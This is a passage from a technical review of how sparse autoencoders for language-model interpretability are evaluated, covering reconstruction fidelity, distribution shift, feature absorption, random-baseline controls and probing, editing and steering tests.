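### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Several groups have tested SAEs under distribution shift by measuring whether SAE latents help a classifier on new data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts, then tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Their notes, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, report that the SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes on the full activation. The team had expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to pick up fewer accidental patterns. The result was one reason the team made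 basic SAE research a lower priority.

Results from other studies are more mixed but not much more encouraging. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* uses datasets from different domains to test whether Gemma 2 recognises that a question can be answered. Probes on the residual stream do better than SAE latents within a domain, and the latents transfer inconsistently to other domains. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs at first looked promising for detecting spurious correlations and poor data, but that simple methods without SAEs did just as well. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that SAE probes do not consistently beat other probes in difficult conditions, and that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

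These results are not measurements of fidelity. An SAE probe uses the latents $f(x)$, often only a few of them, while fidelity concerns the whole reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction is a linear function of the latents, so for any direction $w$,

$$w^{\top}\hat{x} = (W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} w)^{\top} f(x) + w^{\top} b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

A linear probe on all the latents can recover anything that a linear probe on $\hat{x}$ can. But a probe limited to five or twenty latents may fail even if the reconstruction is perfect, because the information is spread over hundreds of latents.

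A small change to these experiments would make them tests of fidelity. Suppose $w$ is the ordinary linear probe, trained on real activations. Its score on a new prompt splits into

$$w^{\top} x = w^{\top}\hat{x} + w^{\top}(x - \hat{x}).$$

If the probe is still accurate on new jailbreaks when it receives $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$, the SAE has kept the information the probe uses, and the problem is how the latents divide it up. If accuracy falls on the new jailbreaks but not on familiar prompts, the SAE has lost that information on unfamiliar text. This test adds one matrix multiplication per prompt.

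Experiments with single latents need similar care. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* finds a refusal latent from one example of a harmful request and uses it to steer Qwen3-4B. The steered model refuses 95% of unsafe prompts in XSTest and 93% in a mixed dataset, but only 55% in WildGuard. The paper takes this as a sign that the latent may transfer unevenly. But without steering, the model already refused fewer prompts in WildGuard (41%) than in the mixed dataset (76%). Steering added 14 points in WildGuard and 17 in the mixed dataset, so most of the difference between them existed before steering.

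*Low resourced languages get jailbroken more* reports a more striking failure. A latent at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B is more active on English prompts that the model refuses, but in Japanese the relation is reversed. The one-sided p-value for English is 0.014, which is weak evidence if the latent was selected as the best of many. The test is only for a positive relation between activity and refusal, so the Japanese p-value of 0.999 corresponds to 0.001 in the opposite direction, and the reversal may be real. However, this is only one latent, and the SAE might still reconstruct Japanese text well using others.

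### Corrupted text and the limits of a bound

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used deliberately damaged text to test their upper bound on a model's loss. They built the pool of allowed latents from clean C4 text and kept it fixed. They measured the bound on 70,000 sequences of clean text, 70,000 in which random tokens replaced 15% of the originals, and 70,000 made entirely of random tokens. They did this at one layer each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In all three models, the bound was below the loss of a uniform guess on clean and slightly damaged text, and above it on random tokens.

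The last result was unavoidable. If each token is a uniform draw from a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, then any prediction $q$ has an expected loss of

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{v} -\log_2 q(v) \;\geq\; \log_2 K,$$

which is the loss of a uniform guess. The original model can't do better than that on random tokens, so no valid upper bound on its loss can be lower. A perfect SAE would have failed the test in the same way.

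The result for slightly damaged text also mostly reflects the model rather than the SAE. In Llama-3-8B, the random tokens alone add about $0.15 \times (16.97 - 5.29) \approx 1.8$ bits to the average loss because they are unpredictable. At layer 30, the floor of the bound on clean text is about 7.2 bits, so it can rise by this much and stay well below the threshold of 16.97. The effect of the SAE on damaged text is measured by the gap between the original and the spliced model, not by whether the bound crosses the threshold.

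A bound computed on clean text would not have covered the damaged text in any case. Hoeffding's inequality, on which it relies, assumes independent samples from one distribution $D$, so its guarantee is only about the average over $D$. More samples from $D$ make that guarantee tighter but add nothing about another distribution $D'$. Since the smoothed loss stays within a range of width $W$, the most one can say without further assumptions is

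$$R_{D'}(M) \leq R_D(M) + W \cdot \mathrm{TV}(D, D').$$

Here $R$ is the model's average loss, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On an even mixture of the two kinds of text, the best possible classifier is right with probability $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. If someone can tell code from web pages 90% of the time, TV is at least 0.8, and the correction for Llama is at least $0.8 \times 16.97 \approx 13.6$ bits. Adding this to the floor at layer 30 gives 20.7 bits, well above the loss of a uniform guess. When two kinds of text are easy to tell apart, a guarantee from one therefore gives no useful bound on the other, and the only remedy is to sample from the second.

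### Whether layer and text interact

Testing every layer on every kind of text would be unnecessary if depth and text had separate effects. Delta loss at layer $\ell$ on text $t$ breaks down in the same way as the scores of different methods did earlier:

$$\Delta_{\ell,t} = \mu + b_\ell + d_t + c_{\ell,t},$$

where $d_t$, the effect of the text, replaces the merit of the method, and $c_{\ell,t}$ is whatever is peculiar to that text at that layer. If the last term is always zero, the layer that is best on web text is best on everything. A researcher could then test all layers on web text and one layer, $m$, on all texts, and calculate the rest:

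$$\Delta_{\ell,t} = \Delta_{\ell,\text{web}} + \Delta_{m,t} - \Delta_{m,\text{web}}.$$

The following grid gives invented values of delta loss, in nats, for three layers of an imaginary model. The two effects add in all but one cell.

| Layer | Web pages | Code | Chat | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Late | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

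Someone who tests all three layers on web pages, and the early layer on all four texts, will predict a loss of $0.06 + 0.16 - 0.10 = 0.12$ nats for Finnish at the middle layer. The true figure is five times as high. Averaging the results by usage also hides this error. If 80% of the text is web pages, 10% code, 9% chat and 1% Finnish, the averages are 0.106 nats for the early layer, 0.071 for the middle and 0.126 for the late. The middle layer has the best average by a clear margin, even though it is by far the worst for Finnish.

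Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's results for Llama-3-8B include something close to a real grid. For the last four layers they tested, the added loss on C4 and the accuracy lost on the three multiple-choice benchmarks are as follows:

| Layer | Added loss on C4 (bits) | WinoGrande (points lost) | PIQA (points lost) | HellaSwag (points lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.44 | 14.5 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
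| 28 | 2.55 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Layer 30 is the best on C4 and HellaSwag and ties for first on PIQA, but layer 24 does the least damage on WinoGrande. If the evaluation used the standard WinoGrande development set of 1,267 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between layers 24 and 30 could be chance. The difference between layers 24 and 28 is twice as large and less likely to be chance. Layer 28 does almost twice as much damage as layer 24 on WinoGrande, though it is slightly better on everything else in the table.

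SAEs at layers 4, 8 and 12 do much more damage than those at layers 24 to 30 on all three benchmarks. So web text seems good enough for finding layers where these SAEs fail badly, but not for choosing between layers that are nearly equal. The columns measure different things, however, and accuracy can stay the same while the model's probabilities change. The limit of 64 active latents may also have caused much of the difference between early and late layers.

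The chat test on Gemma 2 9B also varies both layer and text. It covers three layers, and both responses and user prompts. Kissane and colleagues tested only a middle layer in each model, and *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* uses only layer 13. Lieberum and colleagues compared fidelity across Pile subsets but not across layers. Their SAEs cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so anyone with those subsets could repeat the comparison at each layer without training anything, and see whether fidelity is worst on Europarl at every layer or only at some.

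## Whether high fidelity shows that the latents are the model's own

Some critics consider fidelity the wrong target, and good scores at every layer and on every kind of text would not satisfy them. FVU, delta loss and KL divergence depend on an SAE only through its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so two SAEs that give the same $\hat{x}$ for every activation get the same scores, even if their latents are very different.

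### The same reconstruction from different latents

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents the concept of fruit by a direction $f_1$ and the word "apple" by a direction $f_2$ at right angles to it, each with strength 1 when active. In recipes, every apple is a fruit, so the model's activation is $f_1$ for other fruit and $f_1 + f_2$ for apples. Two SAEs can reconstruct both perfectly:

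| SAE | Decoder directions | Latents active on other fruit | Latents active on apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| B | $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ | 1 | 1 |

SAE A's latents match the model's own directions. In SAE B, the fruit latent switches off whenever the text mentions an apple, because the apple latent already includes the fruit direction. Researchers call this feature absorption. Both SAEs have perfect fidelity on recipes, but B has a lower L0, so a sparsity penalty favours B even though its apple latent doesn't match the model's own direction.

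A different kind of text can distinguish the two SAEs. In business news, "Apple" is a company, so the model's activation is $f_2$ alone. SAE A reconstructs it exactly. SAE B activates its apple latent and outputs $f_1 + f_2$, which wrongly includes the fruit feature $f_1$, so its squared error equals the squared length of the activation. Fidelity on unfamiliar text can therefore be evidence about the latents if that text separates features that always occur together in the training text. The critics' argument holds fully only for SAEs whose reconstructions match on all the text tested.

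Absorption can get worse while fidelity improves. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures both as training data grows, for SAEs at four levels of sparsity. Ten times as much data raised loss recovered by less than 0.01. It also lowered an absorption score by 0.17 to 0.18, for example from 0.517 to 0.349 in the sparsest SAEs, where a lower score means more absorption. All the SAEs tested have an L0 of at least 430, well above the usual range, so the size of the effect may differ in sparser ones.

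Training the same SAE twice can also produce different latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same decoder directions and activations, apart from their order and sign. As described earlier, only 8% of the most important latents in a standard SAE at layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B had a close match in one trained from another seed. If two SAEs with similar fidelity share so few latents, they can't both contain the model's own set. Even if the seeds agreed, the latents might not be the model's own, because both runs could learn SAE B.

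### Recovering known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests recovery directly, on artificial activations whose features the experimenters know. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features are active at a time. In one version of the data, all features are equally common. In the other, their frequencies range from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100.

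The experimenters trained four kinds of SAE, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so the number per token can vary. Matryoshka SAEs use nested sets of latents, and each set has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, the same as the data. A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction is above 0.8.

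| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varying frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three SAEs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. The clearest result came with varying frequencies, where all four SAEs explained about 71% but TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. The paper suggests that TopK does better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

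The low percentages partly reflect how the experimenters count. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, but the count gives a rare feature the same weight as a common one. With frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, the most common fraction $q$ of features accounts for a share

$$\frac{1 - 10^{-4.3q}}{1 - 10^{-4.3}}$$

of all activations. For $q = 0.08$ this is about 55%, and for $q = 0.43$ it is about 99%. So an SAE that recovers only the most common 8% of features has the right directions for over half of what happens in the data. That may be enough for some purposes, but not for someone looking for a rare and dangerous feature.

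The explained variance of 71% is also well below the 100% that the true features would reach with the same number active, so the experiment doesn't show that an SAE could miss most features and still reconstruct almost perfectly. The recipe and apple examples show that this is possible in principle.

#### How realistic the artificial data are

Real activations, however, may be quite different from the artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges that its artificial features are independent, while real ones are correlated, and argues that realistic data would only be harder. But realistic data may be easier in one respect, because the artificial data are very crowded, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions. The paper's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have 160 latents active in 2,304 dimensions, a ratio of 7% instead of 20%. If the model's features are about as sparse as those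 latents, they interfere with one another less than the artificial ones do.

The paper also tests the same designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial data with correlated features. It measures recovery there as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest decoder direction. With a target L0 of 20, the results are:

| SAE | Variance explained | Average similarity to true features |
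|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

The paper takes this as confirmation that SAEs can reconstruct well and still miss the features. But explained variance ranks the four SAEs in the same order as recovery does. With a target of 100, the two rankings differ only on BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which are nearly tied on both measures. On these data, a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found the features, but scoring higher than another SAE at the same L0 is decent evidence that it has come closer.

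The problem may not be limited to SAEs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), which also uses data with known features, keeps a trained SAE's decoder but replaces the encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each input. This hardly improves recovery, because the decoder directions are wrong. But with 5,000 features, an older dictionary learning method that uses the same kind of search also fails, with an average cosine similarity to the true directions of only about 0.25. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) concludes from earlier tests of this kind that it is still unclear when SAEs recover the true features.

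### Partly random SAEs on real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a different test there. If a score is good evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE that couldn't learn them should score much worse. The paper compares ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
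- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The experimenters trained them on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent. Causal editing is the score on RAVEL, the benchmark of targeted edits.

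| Layer | SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.512 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.509 |
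| | Frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.493 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.492 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close. One language model wrote a description of each latent from the text that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which passages would activate the latent. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, however, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

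The claim in the paper's abstract that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. In the paper's own statistical tests on BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three seeds each, the other comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines equal the fully trained SAE. The headline figures also come from different baselines. At layer 12, the frozen decoder comes closest to the fully trained SAE on probing but is far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder is level with the fully trained SAE on editing but further behind on probing. Requiring an SAE to beat every baseline on every test would be stricter than any single comparison.

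Explained variance separates trained SAEs from random ones better than the tests meant to go beyond it. The SAE with a frozen decoder explains a third less variance than the fully trained SAE at layer 12, but its probing accuracy is only 4% lower. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran a similar control outside language models and also found that trained SAEs reconstruct better than the random baseline at every L0.

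#### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest overall, so much depends on whether its directions are really close to random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. But this only rules out an almost exact match. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. The constraint allows

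$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

and training is free to choose $u$. A feature of the model will be almost at right angles to $r$, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore point towards a real feature about thirty times as strongly as chance would allow.

Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, but probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. Even then, a latent can have a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature. The soft-frozen results are good evidence that an SAE can score well when its directions are far from exact, but weaker evidence that it can score well without learning anything about the model's features. The frozen decoder is the stricter control, and its explained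 variance is much worse.

The paper also reports that the partly random versions of TopK SAEs score close to fully trained ones on real activations, and infers that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over. That doesn't follow, because if these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, they can't show that TopK has failed to find them. The paper's wider conclusion is more careful, presenting the results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than of SAEs.

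### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another control is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights were either the random values from before training or noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. One kind of copy kept the trained token embeddings and had everything else randomised. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector in place of each token, so the same word got a different vector each time it appeared.

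In many settings, explained variance and interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random models. The control with random tokens did much worse, and its interpretability scores were close to chance. The difference between trained and random models was larger in small models such as Pythia-70M than in Pythia-6.9B. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

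A transformer with random weights still produces meaningful activations, because it receives real text and the same token produces related activations each time. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might describe this simple processing faithfully. Their result shows that good scores are not evidence of *learned* computation, because text alone can supply enough structure for an SAE to find.

The comparison does not include loss recovered. Heap and colleagues regard the score as meaningful only for the trained model, because a random model predicts text so badly that splicing in a reconstruction hardly changes its loss. KL divergence would at least be defined, but it would need a baseline for models whose predictions barely depend on their activations.

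Depth matters here too. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. For each latent, they measured how widely its strongest activations spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, entropy rises with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models, it tends to be lower and doesn't rise in this way. A comparison at an early layer could therefore miss a difference that is clear later on. Entropy is a rough measure of abstraction, however, since the control with random tokens has high entropy at every depth without representing anything abstract.

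### Equal error, different readouts

The proof in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstructions with equal error can preserve different readouts, mentioned earlier, uses a construction small enough to work through. Take two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, as the rows of a matrix $X$, and two reconstructions of them:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{X}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{X}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

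Both reconstructions use the same two decoder directions, with one active latent per activation, and have a total squared error of $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so neither L0 nor reconstruction error distinguishes them.

Now fit a ridge probe, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, to each of the three matrices. For targets $y$ on $n$ examples, its predictions are $K_X\,y$, where

$$K_X = X(X^{\top}X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}$$

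and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. With $n = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a probe trained to output 1 on an example whose only non-zero entry is $t$, and 0 on the other, predicts $t^2/(t^2 + 1)$ for that example. This is 0.5 when $t = 1$ and about 0.69 when $t = 1.5$. A probe that picks out the first example therefore changes its prediction on $\hat{X}_1$ but not on $\hat{X}_2$, and a probe that picks out the second does the reverse. The squared change is 0.037 in each case. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves that such a pair exists for every positive $\lambda$, although the difference shrinks towards zero as the penalty does.

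The proof concerns what a reconstruction preserves, not which latents produced it, since both reconstructions share the same latents.

The paper reports the same kind of difference in GPT-2 small, between SAEs trained with and without an extra penalty on changes in probe predictions. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on the residual stream after block 8. In three pairs of runs, the penalty reduced the changes in probe predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% on held-out activations. It barely changed reconstruction error and lowered KL divergence on web text by 1% to 2.6%.

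But the SAEs with the penalty did worse on a task where the model has to predict which of two people's names comes next. Unmodified GPT-2 is right 99.66% of the time. In all three pairs of SAEs, accuracy was lower with the penalised SAE spliced in than with the ordinary one, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. An SAE can therefore be slightly better on both standard kinds of fidelity and still preserve a particular behaviour less well.

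### Shuffling the latents

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal test whether the identity of the latents matters to the reconstruction at all. They draw one random permutation $\pi$ of an SAE's latents and use it for every input. If the encoder gives latent $j$ an activation of $c_j$, the decoder applies that value to the direction of latent $\pi(j)$ instead:

$$\hat{x}_{\pi} = \sum_j c_j\, d_{\pi(j)} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

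This leaves the number of active latents and the strength of their activations unchanged, but it greatly increased the gap between the original model's loss and the spliced model's in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Sparsity and activation strength alone can't explain the original fidelity, so the match between encoder and decoder must matter.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal caution that this doesn't show the latents are interpretable, because a dictionary with no interpretable directions could be just as sensitive to shuffling. SAE B from the fruit example would fail after shuffling, even though its apple latent is wrong. So presumably would an SAE with a frozen decoder, because its encoder has learned which random directions to combine. Almost any SAE that reconstructs well depends on activating the right decoder directions, so failing after shuffling is little evidence that those directions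 are the model's own.

### Probing, editing and steering

Defenders of fidelity tests can accept all this and treat high fidelity as necessary but not sufficient, since a poor score is still evidence that the description is incomplete. They would then need other tests to show that the latents match the model's features, and those tests also have weaknesses.

Probing with one latent means picking the best of 73,728 for each concept, so some will fit by chance even when their directions are random. Using five latents separates partly random SAEs from fully trained ones a little better. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the best partly random BatchTopK SAE is 4.0% behind the fully trained one with one latent and 6.0% behind with five. SAE probes have also done poorly on new kinds of data, as the previous section described.

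Causal editing tests more directly what the model uses. RAVEL first trains a mask to select some of the latents. To make the model place Paris in Japan, it then replaces the values of those latents at "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo". The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at leaving others, such as the language people speak in Paris, unchanged. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5.

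At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, every SAE in the table scores between 0.49 and 0.54. The fully trained SAEs barely do better than no edit, so the baselines' similar scores there mean very little. One JumpReLU baseline at the Llama layer explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485. By these layers, the model may already have copied the facts about Paris to other positions, where an edit at "Paris" can't change them. Layer 12 of Gemma is the only one of the three layers where the editing test has much power, and there the fully trained SAE clearly beats the frozen decoder.

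Steering can't always identify the right direction either. Adding SAE B's apple direction, $f_1 + f_2$, to an activation would effectively push the model towards apples, because it contains the true apple direction. Ablating the fruit latent in a recipe for apple pie would reveal more. In SAE A, this removes the fruit direction and should change the model's predictions, but in SAE B the latent is already off, so ablating it changes nothing even though the model still represents fruit. Tests of this kind need text where the concept is present but the latent might be off, and a search through the latent's strongest activations will never find such text.

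Except for Heap and colleagues' test, these tests also cover very few layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses two layers of one model and one of another. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* reports its main results at one layer, with a single-seed check at block 4, and the shuffling test covers one layer in each of three models. SAEBench's probing and unlearning scores also change with depth, so a good result on such a test at one layer is no safer to generalise to other layers than a good fidelity score.

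Negative results depend less on the choice of layer. If a partly random SAE scores as well as a fully trained one at even a single layer, a high score isn't enough to show that an SAE's latents are the model's own, provided the test can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones at that layer. Researchers would need positive results at many layers, each compared with a random baseline at the same layer, to show that SAEs have found a model's features throughout.
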